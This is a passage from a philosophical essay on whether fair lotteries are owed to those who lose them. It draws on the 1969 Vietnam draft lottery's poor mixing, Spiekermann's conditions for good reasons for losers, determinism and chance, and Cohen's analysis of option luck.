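0.71 = 0.5 × (living after an even chance) + 0.5 × (dying after an even chance).

If living is worth 1 however it came about, then dying after a fair toss must be worth about 0.41. The patient who died would have kept about two fifths of the value of survival, which is absurd. If dying is always worth 0, then living after a fair toss must be worth about 1.41, and the winner's life is better because she might have lost it. A curve that bends less than the square root gives less startling numbers, but the extra value still has to go to the winner, the loser or both, and the theory does not determine which. The theory even allows the loser to be worse off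 than if she had never had a chance, provided that the winner gains enough.

Bradley evidently thinks that some of the value of a chance goes to the loser, since he suggests that winning nothing may be less bad for someone who had a chance than for someone who had none. Stefánsson also wants to allow that a chance can be good for a person even if it fails, though he thinks only objective chances could be. But the value that decreases in his account is moral value, and he says his case for the toss does not depend on the chance being good for the patient. A patient who lost the toss could therefore accept his whole theory and still hold that the chance did her no good.

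The theory also has odd consequences. Stefánsson considers a choice between almost certainly saving one person and giving each of a million doomed people a one-in-a-million chance. With the square root, the first option scores about 1 and the second scores 1,000. If the million chances are independent, the second option has a 37 percent probability of saving nobody. He compares objections to this result with the mistake of ignoring very small effects on very many people, and suggests that anyone who still objects could limit how far small benefits add up. But almost all of that 1,000 comes from chances that will fail, and it's hard to name anybody who is better off for having had them.

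Eyal objects that the theory implies people should pay to move a danger around. During an air raid, someone can switch off a streetlamp that is drawing bombers to one house, but the bombs will then fall on another house in the same crowded city. Stefánsson accepts that there is a reason to pay for this if the new target is random, and admits that some readers will find that hard to believe.

A difficulty for Bradley is that his view can favor an unequal lottery between patients with equal claims. If one patient's benefit equals the square root of their chance and the other's equals the chance itself, the best lottery gives the first a quarter and the second three quarters. The total benefit is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, against 1.21 for a fair coin, but the patient who gains more from a small chance gets the smaller one. Bradley suggests that what matters is how good a chance is for someone, not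 how much they like it, and that the same chance may be equally good for everyone, though he says he does not know whether it is.

### The clash with state-by-state reasoning

Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* needs only a weak version of the idea. In economics, the Pigou-Dalton principle is that it is better to give a fixed benefit to the worse off of two people. Stefánsson applies it to chances of survival. Ahmed has a 50 percent chance of surviving the year and Bogart has a 67 percent chance. They are alike in every other way that matters, and someone can add ten percentage points to either chance. Stefánsson holds that Ahmed should get them, since Bogart has a weaker claim because his chance is already better. The same principle favours tossing a coin for the kidney.

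It therefore conflicts with State Dominance, the principle behind the argument against the toss. Stefánsson rejects State Dominance for choices that affect several people, using an example that doesn't involve fair draws. One person enjoys risk and another hates it. A planner can give the first an even gamble between well-being levels of 30 and 70 and the second a certain 50, or the reverse. In each state of the world, the two options lead to the same levels with the names swapped, so an impartial planner who accepts State Dominance must be indifferent, even though both people prefer the first option.

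This is a good reason to doubt that State Dominance always holds, but it gives little support to tossing a coin for the kidney. The planner in the example goes wrong by ignoring what everybody wants. In the kidney case, people don't all want the same thing, because the patient who would get the kidney outright has every reason to prefer that to a toss. Stefánsson anticipates the objection that his example covers only people with different attitudes to risk. He answers that once State Dominance has one exception, it is hard to see why unequal chances should not be another. He thereby puts the burden of proof on his opponents, but gives them little reason to accept it.

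He also disagrees with Broome about what kind of thing unfairness is. Both think it depends partly on what might have happened, but Broome treats it as a property of the outcome, while Stefánsson treats it as a relation between outcomes, a view he has called modal consequentialism. When the patient loses a fair toss, her death is related to another possible outcome, in which the coin fell the other way and she lived. If the doctors simply choose the other patient, there is no such alternative. Stefánsson doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument for his description. He regards it as a modelling choice, to be judged by how useful it is for the question at hand. It is quite useful for the loser's question, because it identifies what the toss changed without implying that she received anything.

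### Whether a finished draw binds

The economist Mark Machina told a story in 1989 about a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Before the toss, her son gets her to sign a statement of this preference. He loses. As she is about to hand the treat to his sister, he shows her the statement and demands another toss, since his mother has admitted she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. She refuses and tells him, "You had your chance."

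If the mother considered only what could still happen, the boy would be right every time he lost a toss. Machina thought she was being consistent. In his view, a risk that someone has already run is used up, like food, but can still matter to what she should do next. On this view, giving the girl the treat after a fair toss is a different act from giving it to her without one. Someone who accepts chance neutrality can't draw this distinction based on the chances alone.

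The boy did have his chance, but that doesn't settle whether it was worth anything to him or why it should stop him complaining now. Stefánsson's discussion of the miners makes these questions harder. Suppose the company had drawn lots to decide who went down the mine, so that every miner had an equal chance of being there when it collapsed. Stefánsson thinks the draw would not weaken the reason to rescue the trapped man. Yet Stefánsson thinks the doctors should not repeat the kidney draw, even though its loser is now as certain to die as the trapped miner.

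His explanation is that the collapse changed people's claims to help, whereas the kidney draw only settled claims they already had. Nissan-Rozen's explanation, as Stefánsson reports it, is more specific: after the draw the winner owns the kidney, and a second draw would be unfair to her. This also explains the mine case, since the miners who stayed above ground did not win the rescue money. On this account, the draw binds the loser because of what it gave the winner. The boy has to accept the result because the treat is now his sister's, and he would have to even if his lost chance were worth nothing.

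Ownership works less well when new people arrive. In a case from Vong, two sailors, A and B, fall overboard, and the ship has only one buoy. The captain draws lots and B wins, but before he can throw the buoy, C and D fall in too. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec 2023) compares three ways of running a second draw. The table gives each sailor's chance in that draw, with the overall chance across both draws in brackets.

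| | Broome's original view | Vong | Le Blevennec |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who lost the first draw | 0 (1/6) | 1/4 (1/4) | 0 (1/4) |
| B, who won it | 1/3 (1/6) | 1/4 (1/4) | 1/2 (1/4) |
| C and D, each | 1/3 (1/3) | 1/4 (1/4) | 1/4 (1/4) |

As Vong understands Broome's original view, A has lost his claim to the buoy because the first draw gave him surrogate satisfaction. Vong objects that C and D then have twice the overall chance of the others merely because they fell in later. He would hold a new draw among all four, because losing a fair draw satisfies a sailor's claim to a fair procedure but not his claim to the benefit.

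Broome replied that this ignores B's victory. If sailors kept falling in, B could win every draw except the last and still drown. Vong answers with a case in which a defective buoy would save a man but cause him a good deal of extra stress. B wins it, but the captain then finds a normal buoy and throws that one to B and the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain that he didn't get the buoy he won, so Vong concludes that winning gave him no special claim to it.

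Le Blevennec reverses the case. B wins the normal buoy, the captain throws him the defective one, and B arrives on deck gasping while A stands there calmly. B could surely ask why A got the buoy that B had won. She concludes that B had a claim to the particular buoy in both cases, and that in Vong's version he keeps quiet only because he benefited. She accepts that, to be consistent, she must also say there is some reason to give B the red buoy he won even if the buoys differ only in colour.

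Her own proposal, which develops a suggestion of Broome's, leaves A out of the second draw and gives his share to B. If B wins again and a fifth sailor falls in, B's chance in the third draw is four fifths and the newcomer's is one fifth. She thinks A has no legitimate complaint, because his overall chance was as good as anyone's and he took part in a fair procedure. But B's overall chance is also a quarter under Vong's plan, and she doesn't think that answers B's complaint. If an equal overall chance doesn't answer B's complaint, it can't answer A's either, so her case has to rest on the special claim that B acquired by winning.

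If so, A's exclusion should end when B no longer needs the buoy. Suppose a passing boat picks B up after C and D have fallen in. Le Blevennec's rule excludes anyone who has already lost a draw for the same buoy, so the captain would apparently have to draw between C and D and let A drown. A is in as much danger as they are, and the captain no longer has to respect B's win, so the only reason left for excluding A is that he has already lost a coin toss.

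## Draft lotteries and other draws fixed in advance

Every draw discussed so far used a fair coin or well-mixed lots. The United States has twice drawn lots for military service and later found that officials had mixed them badly. Nobody had cheated, but the poor mixing made some men more likely than others to go to war.

In 1940 each local draft board shuffled its men's registration cards and numbered them. National officials then drew numbers from 1 to 9,000 out of a glass bowl, and the boards called up their men in that order. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, says the officials emptied the numbered capsules into the bowl a hundred or so at a time, roughly in sequence, and stirred them with a paddle made from a rafter of Independence Hall. Witnesses said the paddle was too small to reach far down. None of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400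 draws. If the capsules had been well mixed, each number would have had about a 73 percent chance of remaining in the bowl that long, and Fienberg puts the chance that all 300 would remain at less than one in 15 × 10⁴⁰.

The lottery of 1 December 1969, during the Vietnam War, used birthdays instead of serial numbers. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2020) report in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* that the system it replaced gave local boards wide discretion, and that poor men and black men were conscripted at higher rates under it. Officials drew 366 capsules on live television, one for each possible birthday. The first date drawn was 14 September, so men born on that day got number 1 and would be called first.

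The draw covered men born from 1944 to 1950, and the highest number the government called was 195, according to the Selective Service System's *Vietnam Lotteries*. The agency's full list of results, *1970 Vietnam Lottery* (2020), shows 195 for 24 September and 196 for 24 October. Men born on 24 September were therefore the last to be called. Those born a month later were not called, because their number was one higher.

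The problem began with how the capsules were loaded. According to Fienberg, two officers filled them one month at a time, starting with January, and used a cardboard divider to push each new month's capsules in with those already in the box. This mixed January's capsules with others eleven times and December's only once. One of the officers shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs, which his colleague counted as further mixing. Nobody stirred the capsules in the bowl, and the people drawing them mostly took them from the top.

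With thorough mixing, the average number for each month should have been close to 183.5. Johnson and colleagues give the actual averages, where a lower number means an earlier call:

| Month | Average number | Month | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
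| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, splits the year in half instead. Of the 183 lowest numbers, 109 went to dates in the second half of the year and 74 to dates in the first. A well-mixed draw would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 tries.

Wasserman opens *Let them Eat Chances* with these two lotteries. Nobody seems to have suspected that anyone intended the poor mixing, knew about it, or expected it to favour a particular group. He takes up the political theorist Jon Elster's question of whether the selection was unfair if it wasn't random.

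### What the December men could complain of

A man born in December who went to Vietnam can't show that he was there because of the cardboard divider and the poor mixing, only that the poor mixing gave him a worse chance than a man born in March. The second half of the year received 109 of the low numbers, roughly 17 more than the 91 or 92 it should have received with thorough mixing. About one in six of its low numbers was therefore extra, but nothing identifies which ones. Better mixing would also have changed everybody's number, so some of the men who went would have stayed at home and others would have gone in their place.

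This makes his case a useful test of whether a fair chance matters apart from the outcome. If it doesn't, it is hard to say what he lost, now that the outcome is known. But if he was owed an equal chance, the government didn't give him one.

The men of 1940 are in a different position, because their boards had shuffled the cards before numbering them. A man whose card became number 450 could as easily have got number 150. If the shuffle was good, every man in a district had the same prospects beforehand, however badly the officials later stirred the bowl. In a later version of his work on lotteries, Elster held that one random event anywhere in the chain, even early, is enough to make the outcome random. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager (1988) agreed, and connected the point with a principle they called convolution.

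The statistician John Tukey illustrated the same idea when the government asked for help with its next lottery. Two people who don't trust each other's coins can both toss and let the result depend on whether the coins match. A two-headed penny does no harm so long as the other coin is fair. For the July 1970 draw, the Selective Service System loaded dates into one rotating cylinder and numbers into another, both in an order taken from random tables, and turned the cylinders for an hour before anyone drew. This time the low numbers divided 94 to 88 between the two halves of the year.

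In the December 1969 draft lottery, no earlier random step gave the men born in the unlucky months a fair chance. Their birthdays were random in a sense, since hardly anyone picks a birthday, and Starr asks his students whether a lottery was really necessary if births are spread evenly over the year. A draw was still needed, because an official who knew everyone's birthday could have picked the months to spare his own sons.

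A well-mixed draw could also have produced exactly the list of December 1969, just as a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row. Tukey wrote that randomness "does not lie in the appearance of a single result", and Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, makes a similar point with a class of twenty pupils in which only ten can receive some good. If an unbiased machine happens to pick every second name on the register, the pupils can accept the result once they are satisfied that the machine is unbiased. If a teacher picks a sequence that looks random, they may well suspect that he chose it to favour his favourites. So the December men's complaint has to be about how the officials arrived at the list, rather than the list itself.

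### A draw that nobody could steer

Spiekermann reads Wasserman as holding that equal epistemic probabilities are enough for a fair lottery. On this reading, a draw should leave everyone equally ignorant, so that nobody can know or steer the result, and objective chance is useful mainly because it reliably does this. Wasserman suggests that an allocator could even use an existing fact that someone is about to discover, such as whether a newly found cluster has an odd or even number of stars. The winner is then fixed before anyone counts the stars, but nobody can favour a claimant because nobody knows who will win.

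The 1969 draft lottery fits this account well. Captain William Pascoe, who was in charge of it, said he didn't know which end of the box he had poured from. Depending on the end, the late months would have been left on top or at the bottom. Even someone who had watched the loading and expected poor mixing couldn't have said beforehand whether January or December was the worse month to be born in. The lottery was like tossing a bent coin when nobody knows which way it is bent. Spiekermann notes that such a coin keeps bias out of a decision, provided that nobody knows the direction of the bend when they decide what heads and tails will stand for.

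On Wasserman's view, then, the men born in December have no complaint about the draw itself. The lottery was supposed to take the choice away from local boards, and it did that as well as a perfectly mixed draw would have.

Someone might object that a result can be unfair even if nobody is to blame. Suppose half the copies of an exam contain a misprint that makes one question impossible. Nobody intended it or knew which pupils would get the faulty copies, but most people would call the marks unfair and want the teacher to correct them. Wasserman has a reasonable reply. The teacher can correct the marks because each pupil's work deserves a particular mark. No particular men deserved to go to Vietnam in 1970, so there was no correct result for the poor mixing to distort. The objection will therefore persuade only someone who already believes that the men deserved equal chances.

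George Sher and Peter Stone side with Wasserman. In *What Makes a Lottery Fair?* (1980), Sher worries that partial motives can influence an arbitrary choice unnoticed, whereas a lottery guarantees impartiality. Stone describes the benefit as "sanitizing" a decision, because a lottery keeps out bad reasons by keeping out all reasons. All three think a lottery is appropriate only when claims are exactly equal, because it is a way to break a tie. Broome's weighted lotteries make sense if a chance is a good that an allocator can hand out in larger and smaller amounts, but not if lotteries are only for breaking ties, since there is no tie when one claim is stronger.

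A draw keeps an allocator's preferences out of the result, but they can still affect her decision to hold one. In one of Spiekermann's examples, an allocator can give a good directly to Y or hold a lottery between Y and Z, but can't give it directly to Z. If she holds the lottery, she may be doing so out of fairness, or because she likes Z and this is the most she can do for him. Al Hashmi argues in *Lotteries and Immigration* that lotteries are not an ideal way to get unbiased decisions when states select immigrants.

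Some sloppy draws also affect groups that people do have feelings about. Elster mentions a case in which defence lawyers challenged jury selection in Atlantic City. The source list had about 180,000 names for 130,000 eligible people, so almost 40 percent of them had a double chance of serving. Officials also selected jurors using the fifth letter of their surnames, which gave some panels large numbers of Jewish names and others large numbers of Italian ones. The court held that this violated the defendant's right to a jury drawn from a representative cross section of the community. As Elster reports it, the ruling did not depend on whether each potential juror had received an equal chance, which is what someone who thinks that lotteries are safeguards would expect.

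### Using the past to prevent cheating

Elster gives a longer history of draws that depend only on people not knowing something. He calls them natural lotteries and takes an example from Thomas Gataker, a seventeenth-century writer on the use of lots. Two travellers disagree about which road to take and agree to follow the next bird that crosses their path. Neither can predict or control the bird, so as far as they know either road is equally likely, even though the bird doesn't choose its direction at random.

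The difficulty is making sure that neither party can rig the draw or secretly know its result. Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian throne would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, and Darius had his horse taken there beforehand to meet a mare. Elster suggests using an event that has already happened, since nobody can tamper with it. To guard against secret knowledge, one party proposes the event and the other decides which result will favour whom, as when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice.

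An event that has already happened may thus be a better safeguard against rigging than a new coin toss. If a loser only wants assurance that nobody arranged her defeat, she should prefer a sealed record from last year to a coin tossed by someone she distrusts.

Elster also holds that the fairness of a lottery depends on whether people believe the device is unbiased. This is plausible as an account of why people accept a draw, but it would have a strange consequence as an account of fairness itself. People thought the draft lottery was unbiased on the night of 1 December. On 4 January the *New York Times* reported that statisticians doubted it. If fairness depended on belief, that report would have made the lottery unfair five weeks after it took place.

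It does matter, though, that the government learned within weeks that the draw had been badly mixed. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's adviser, learned from a memorandum of 13 December that the dates from late in the year had come out first, and Nixon heard about it before the end of the month. The government improved the next lottery but still called men by the numbers from this one. By then every man knew his number, so a politician would have had good reason to support or oppose a second draw depending on whether his son was born in December or March. A decision to draw again would have been open to the kind of influence the lottery was meant to prevent. So a person who values lotteries for their impartiality has some reason to keep a draw he knows was badly mixed, but someone who thinks the men were owed equal chances should have wanted a new one, at least before the first of them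 left.

### What careless mixing expresses

Wasserman also argues that a lottery can show people that the allocator respects them equally, partly through the care the allocator takes in running it. This gives the December men further grounds for complaint. When the government drew lots for the First World War in 1917, Secretary of War Newton Baker promised to preserve both fairness and "all those appearances of fairness which are necessary to satisfy the country". The officials who ran the 1969 lottery could have read about the failure of the 1940 lottery, since the director of the draft had acknowledged it in a report to the president. Fienberg concludes that they had not learned from their predecessors' errors.

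A man whose life depended on those capsules could fairly say that somebody should have stirred them. He could say so even if he was lucky, and even if he was born in March and the error favoured him, because the officials took no more care over his life than over a December man's. He wouldn't be complaining that the government should have given him a better chance. But he would lose this complaint if the officials had followed the best advice available and the capsules had still mixed badly because of some property of the plastic that nobody understood. The December men's odds would have been just as bad, and if they would still have had a complaint, the expressive account has missed something.

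### Spiekermann's four draws

Spiekermann grants that draws based on old or hidden facts can be impartial. But in *Good reasons for losers* (2022), he argues that an allocator should also be able to tell the loser truthfully that the odds were fair and that she could easily have won.

All four of his cases concern two people, Y and Z, with equally strong and urgent claims to one indivisible good. They can't consent beforehand to any procedure, and the allocator, who is known to be impartial, needs a rule for every case of this kind. As far as anybody knows, the two are equally likely to win in each case.

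In the first case the allocator tosses a coin. In the second, which Spiekermann calls Symmetric Conception, she knows that exactly one of the two people was conceived on an even date of the month, but not which one. She finds out with an easy test and gives that person the good.

Suppose Z loses under this rule. He could have won only if he had been conceived on a different day. But then a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilised the egg, producing a person with different genes, and Spiekermann assumes that such a person would not be Z. On that assumption, Z could not have won, though another child of the same parents might have.

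In Asymmetric Conception, the allocator gives the good to Y if Y was conceived on an even date, and otherwise to Z. The odds are still even, but only Z, if he loses, can truthfully be told that he would have won had Y been conceived a day earlier. Z can easily imagine a stranger being conceived on a different day without changing anything about himself.

The fourth case is based on the lotteries by which some Dutch universities once allocated places on popular courses. Spiekermann imagines that each applicant received a number, that a low number got Y into Amsterdam and a high one got Z into Groningen, and that both were pleased. Twenty-five years later they compete for something else, and the allocator gives it to Y because Y's old number was lower. With a lower number, Z would have been genetically the same person, but he would have studied in another city, made different friends, loved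 different people and become a rather different man of fifty, so the claim that he could easily have won is about that other man.

These cases lead to four requirements:

- **Identity preservation:** the same individual who lost could have won under the same rule, and this was reasonably likely.
- **Easy reversal:** only a small change in events would have reversed the result.
- **Psychological similarity:** in the likeliest ways for the loser to have won, the winner would have been much like the person who in fact lost.
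- **Symmetry:** the rule doesn't give one possible loser a better reason of this kind than the other.

| | Same individual could have won | Easy to reverse | Similar personality | Same reason for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric Conception | No | Yes, setting identity aside | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Conception | Only Z | Yes, setting identity aside | Only Z | No |
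| University number | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |

An obvious objection to the table is that Z could have won with the same life if the allocator had decided that the *higher* university number would win. Spiekermann rules this out because it changes the rule, and the fact that a different rule would have favoured Z does not support the rule that the allocator used. He also has to exclude cases in which chance decides who counts as Y and who as Z, since that would be a second lottery.

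These exclusions are reasonable in a thought experiment, but they show how easily an allocator could repair the old draws. She could let one claimant propose the university numbers and have the other call high or low, as Elster recommends. The loser would then know that she could have won if the call had gone the other way. Spiekermann accepts something similar for scratch cards. The printer has already determined which cards will win, but a buyer who loses could easily have taken the next card.

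### Respect and disappointed hopes

He gives two reasons why this should matter to the loser, one of which is respect. He imagines a Republican, Robert, telling his former partner Dina, a Democratic activist, that her politics are a pity because the two of them would have got on so well without them. Robert fails to respect Dina because he is wishing for a woman who would not be her. Similarly, an allocator who uses the old university numbers is in effect telling Z that he could have won if he had been someone else.

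The comparison is a little unfair to the allocator. Robert wants Dina to be different, whereas the allocator has no wishes about Z and has just found an old list of numbers. Her choice might be insulting if the number recorded something about Z, such as how well he did at school, but it doesn't, and she could say so.

The other reason concerns hope. The loser of a coin toss can look back and see that she really could have won until the coin was in the air, but the loser in the university case hoped for something that had been impossible for twenty-five years. Spiekermann calls what she feels when she finds this out "retroactive disillusion", and thinks people have good reason to avoid hopes that rest on false beliefs.

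That is true of anyone who believed the result was still open. But people often hope about things they know are already settled. Someone waiting for a biopsy result hopes the lump is harmless, knowing that it already is or isn't. If the news is bad, she has been unlucky, but her hope wasn't a mistake. Z can hope in the same way if the allocator says plainly that she is about to look up an old number.

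The two reasons can also conflict. Suppose the university drew the numbers twenty-five years ago, sealed them in envelopes and never used them. A different number would then have made Z the winner without changing his friends, his marriage or his opinions, so this draw seems to pass all four requirements. Yet its result was as settled as that of the old university draw, and if that draw gave Z false hopes, so does this one. A coin that has already landed under a cup raises the same difficulty. Spiekermann's requirements are better at detecting draws that helped make the loser who he is than draws that have simply already happened.

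His argument is most convincing about Asymmetric Conception. Y loses because of a fact about himself without which he wouldn't exist, while Z could have lost only because of a fact about somebody else. Y could naturally feel that the rule had singled him out. An allocator who could have tossed a coin would struggle to explain why she used this rule instead, and Spiekermann needs only that comparison. He claims that a draw with better reasons for its losers is preferable when other things are equal. Tossing a coin takes almost no effort, so even a very small advantage is enough to justify it. That leaves open how much the better reason is worth when providing it has a drawback, for instance if the old numbers are ready now and a proper draw would take a week that the claimants can't spare.

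The draft lottery has almost the opposite fault from the university numbers. A man born on 24 September 1950 had the last number that the government called, and if a hand had gone into the bowl at a slightly different angle, he might have stayed at home with nothing else about him changed. "You could easily have won" was true of him. It was true even of men with December birthdays, since 12 December got number 314 and 15 December got 320. But an official could not truthfully have told them that their objective chances were equal, which Spiekermann's reason for the loser also requires.

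### If every result is fixed in advance

All of this assumes that a coin toss can go either way. If determinists are right that the laws of nature fix every result in advance, the kidney patient's coin was always going to come up heads. She may then wonder how her draw was any better than one based on her date of conception.

In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) represent a possible history of a system as a path through its possible states. A history is deterministic if, at every moment, the laws allow only one continuation of what has happened so far. An event can have a chance above zero only if it occurs in some continuation that the laws allow. In a deterministic history, then, whatever occurs in the one allowed continuation has a chance of one, and everything else has a chance of zero. On this view, which List and Pivato call orthodox and attribute to Karl Popper and David Lewis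 among others, any other probability in a deterministic world measures somebody's ignorance.

Philosophers who accept this conclusion are called incompatibilists about chance. Spiekermann counts Sher and Johann Frick among them. Frick, a contractualist, thinks that only epistemic probability should matter to the people in a draw. He imagines someone holding a ticket in a lottery decided by a truly random quantum process. The holder is offered a little cash to exchange it for a ticket with the same odds in a lottery whose winning number is already fixed. Frick sees no good reason to refuse. He also thinks it is no worse to lose through a deterministic process than through a random one, since a chance of a good has value only because the good does.

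Frick is surely right about the exchange, at least for people who care only about the prize. Spiekermann replies that people may also care about the process without being irrational. His better answer is that Frick's example is about which ticket to buy before the draw, which Spiekermann was never asking. A reason for accepting a loss may depend on facts that would be worth nothing to a buyer.

Compatibilists hold that a deterministic world can contain real chances. List and Pivato argue that the number of futures open to a system depends on how finely one describes it. Two spinning coins might differ only in the positions of a few molecules, yet be determined to land differently, one heads and the other tails. Each coin has only one possible future when described molecule by molecule, but if we describe only speed, height and spin, the coins are in the same state, and that state has two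 possible futures. There can then be a one-half chance of heads at the level of coins, even though there is no chance at the level of molecules.

The standard objection is that the one half still measures ignorance about the molecules. List and Pivato answer that objective chance and ignorance differ at every level of description. The positions of single molecules are not facts at the level of coins, so a person could know every coin-level fact about a coin in the air and still be unable to say how it will land. Once the coin is under the cup, how it landed is a coin-level fact, and someone who doesn't know it is merely uninformed. So tossing a coin still differs from lifting a cup to see how one landed, even if the molecules determine the result.

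Spiekermann adopts a view of this kind. He points out that predicting a good toss would take infinitely precise measurements of the coin, the throw, the air and the floor, which no human observer will ever have, but anyone who looks can find conception dates and old university numbers. He also appeals to ordinary speech. People say that a team could easily have won or that a golfer could have holed a short putt, and an incompatibilist who accepts determinism has to treat all such remarks as mistakes or find some other meaning for them.

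They may not be so hard to reinterpret. "You could easily have won" might mean only that a tiny difference in the throw would have brought the coin down on the other side. A determinist can accept that, because it describes how sensitive the coin is to its starting conditions and doesn't require that the actual conditions allowed more than one result. The remark would be false about a two-headed coin, which lands heads however anyone throws it. So it would still separate good draws from rigged ones, and someone who doesn't believe in deterministic chance at all could give the loser Spiekermann's reason.

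It is harder to give the kidney patient an agreed account of what her chance was. Seamus Bradley's survey *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?* (2017) describes deep disagreements about this (he is not the Bradley who wrote with Stefánsson). Some philosophers take a chance to be a tendency that helps to bring about the result of a particular toss. Others, following Lewis, take it to depend on patterns across the whole history of the world, including future tosses. Philosophers also disagree about whether a single toss has a chance of its own or has one only as a member of a long series. If only the series does, then telling the patient that she had an even chance is telling her how coins generally behave. That may be true and relevant, but it's hard to think of it as something she was given.

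Determinism therefore threatens the view that a lottery distributes a good more than the view that it keeps improper influences out of a decision. Wasserman's kind of lottery works just as well if determinism is true. Spiekermann thinks this view has a drawback, since anyone who holds it must also approve of the bent coin.

Compatibilism also brings the two sides closer than they first appear. The compatibilist calls a coin toss chancy because nobody could have known how it would land, while the impartial allocator uses it because nobody did know. In most lotteries both are true. Only the second is true when someone could have found out the answer but didn't, as in December 1969. Captain Pascoe didn't know whether he was putting the late months at the top or bottom of the bowl, but he could have found out by marking one end of the box.

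## A bet between two equals

Unlike the men in the 1969 draft lottery, people who gamble with each other have agreed to let chance decide the outcome. Suppose two friends have $100,000 each and are alike in their needs, circumstances and taste for gambling. Each bets $50,000 against the other on the toss of a fair coin. One ends up with $150,000 and the other with $50,000.

In *Fairness and Legitimacy in Justice, And: Does Option Luck Ever Preserve Justice?*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) asks whether the result of a bet like this is just. Almost everyone thinks the winner may keep the money. The loser had an even chance, but he also agreed to the bet, and either fact might explain why he has to accept losing. If the even chance explains it, an even chance may also explain why the kidney patient has to accept losing, though she never agreed to a toss. If his agreement explains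 it, his case doesn't help us decide what to say to her.

### Luck that people choose

Cohen was arguing against Ronald Dworkin, who divided luck into two kinds. Option luck is how "deliberate and calculated gambles turn out" when the gambler should have seen the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out. In Dworkin's example, someone who develops cancer in the course of a normal life has had bad brute luck, but a heavy smoker who develops it may have taken a gamble and lost.

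Luck egalitarianism, which grew out of this distinction, is the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. The standard version makes an exception for option luck. If two people start with just shares and gamble freely, the shares they end up with are also just.

Dworkin defended the exception by appealing to the kinds of lives people want. If winners had to share with losers, nobody could really gamble, and both friends would lose a way of life they prefer, in which they accept the risk of losing for a chance to win. Daniel Markovits adds that the friends intended to end the evening unequal, since a bet is meant to have that result, so letting it stand respects the terms they set for each other.

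Neither argument depends on the odds being even. Both apply equally well to someone who buys one ticket in a lottery with a million.

### Unfair, but nobody may complain

Cohen agreed that the result should stand but denied that this makes it fully just, because he thought a result could be legitimate and still be unfair. Butt (2012) explains in *Option luck, gambling, and fairness* that a result is legitimate, in Cohen's sense, if nobody has a just grievance against it. At the least, this means the loser can't complain if nobody reverses it.

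Cohen compared the bet to a gift. In his example, the members of a group own equal shares, and they all agree to give half of what each has to two members. Nobody can complain, because everybody agreed. But the new shares are far from equal, and they fail the test of fairness that the old ones met. Similarly, he thought the friends' agreement makes the result of their bet legitimate without making it fair.

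The comparison isn't exact, because the group chose the distribution it got, whereas the losing friend agreed only to a risk of losing and hoped to win. Still, this hardly gives him a complaint, since he would have kept the winnings under the same agreement.

The winner keeps the money whether the result is just or only legitimate. But Cohen suggested that the distinction might matter for taxation and inheritance, because a winner could have less right to leave his heirs gambling winnings than money he had earned.

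We can also test the distinction with a windfall. Suppose an uncle dies and leaves $100,000 for his executor to divide between the friends as justice requires. If their present shares are entirely just, the executor should presumably give them $50,000 each. If those shares are unfair but beyond complaint, he has a reason to give it all to the loser, which would bring both friends to $150,000 without taking anything from the winner. But then both would have what they would have had without the bet, and even the loser probably wouldn't think he was owed that. This is some evidence for Dworkin's view. Williams (2013), in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice*, also defends it against Cohen, arguing that choice can sometimes make an inequality just and not merely legitimate.

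### Taking away the consent, then the odds

Suppose the friends never bet, and a city official instead tosses a coin and moves $50,000 from one friend's bank account to the other's. The odds, stakes and result are the same as before, but now the loser can demand his money back, and telling him that he might have won would not answer his complaint. The even chance does make a small difference, because it would be worse if the official always took from the friend he disliked. But it only makes the choice of victim fairer. The same is true for anyone who is exposed, without being asked, to a risk they could have been spared, whether from a dam or an AI system, but not for the kidney patients, because one of them had to go without.

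Now suppose that both friends agree but the odds are bad. Odds can be bad in two ways, which Butt separates. A bet is fair in the statistical sense if it pays back its stake on average. If the stake is *w*, and the bet pays *x*₁ with probability *p* and otherwise *x*₂, then it is fair when

*w* = *p* × *x*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *x*₂.

For each friend, in thousands of dollars, this is 50 = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.

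A bet can be fair in this sense even if the gamblers' chances of winning are unequal. In one of Butt's examples, A bets that a die will land on 1 or 2, at odds of two to one. A will probably lose, but a win pays twice what a loss costs, so on average A breaks even. Equal chances don't guarantee a fair bet, either. If A pays B £100 on heads and B pays A £200 on tails, they are equally likely to win, but B loses £50 on average.

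If B understands these terms, accepts them and loses, he has no more to complain about than Cohen's loser. He may have been foolish to accept, or he may have enjoyed the gamble. Casino customers regularly accept worse than fair odds. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, red wins on 18 numbers and loses on 19, so a $50,000 bet on red loses about $1,350 on average.

If two friends bet on a coin that one of them knows is weighted, the other can ask for his money back if he loses, because he agreed to an even chance and didn't get one. He would have no such complaint if his friend had told him about the weighting and he had bet anyway. So the loser of a bet is owed a fair chance only if it was part of the deal.

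### Two gamblers with nothing to tell them apart

Butt is willing to accept that the coin toss has an unfair result, but he thinks Cohen was wrong to generalize from it to all chosen gambles. His argument relies on the principle that an inequality is fair only if it results from a morally relevant difference between people. Cohen's friends are identical in every way that matters to justice, and they take the same risk. This symmetry makes the procedure fair, but it also prevents the result from being fair, because calling heads rather than tails can't make it fair for one of them to be $100,000 richer.

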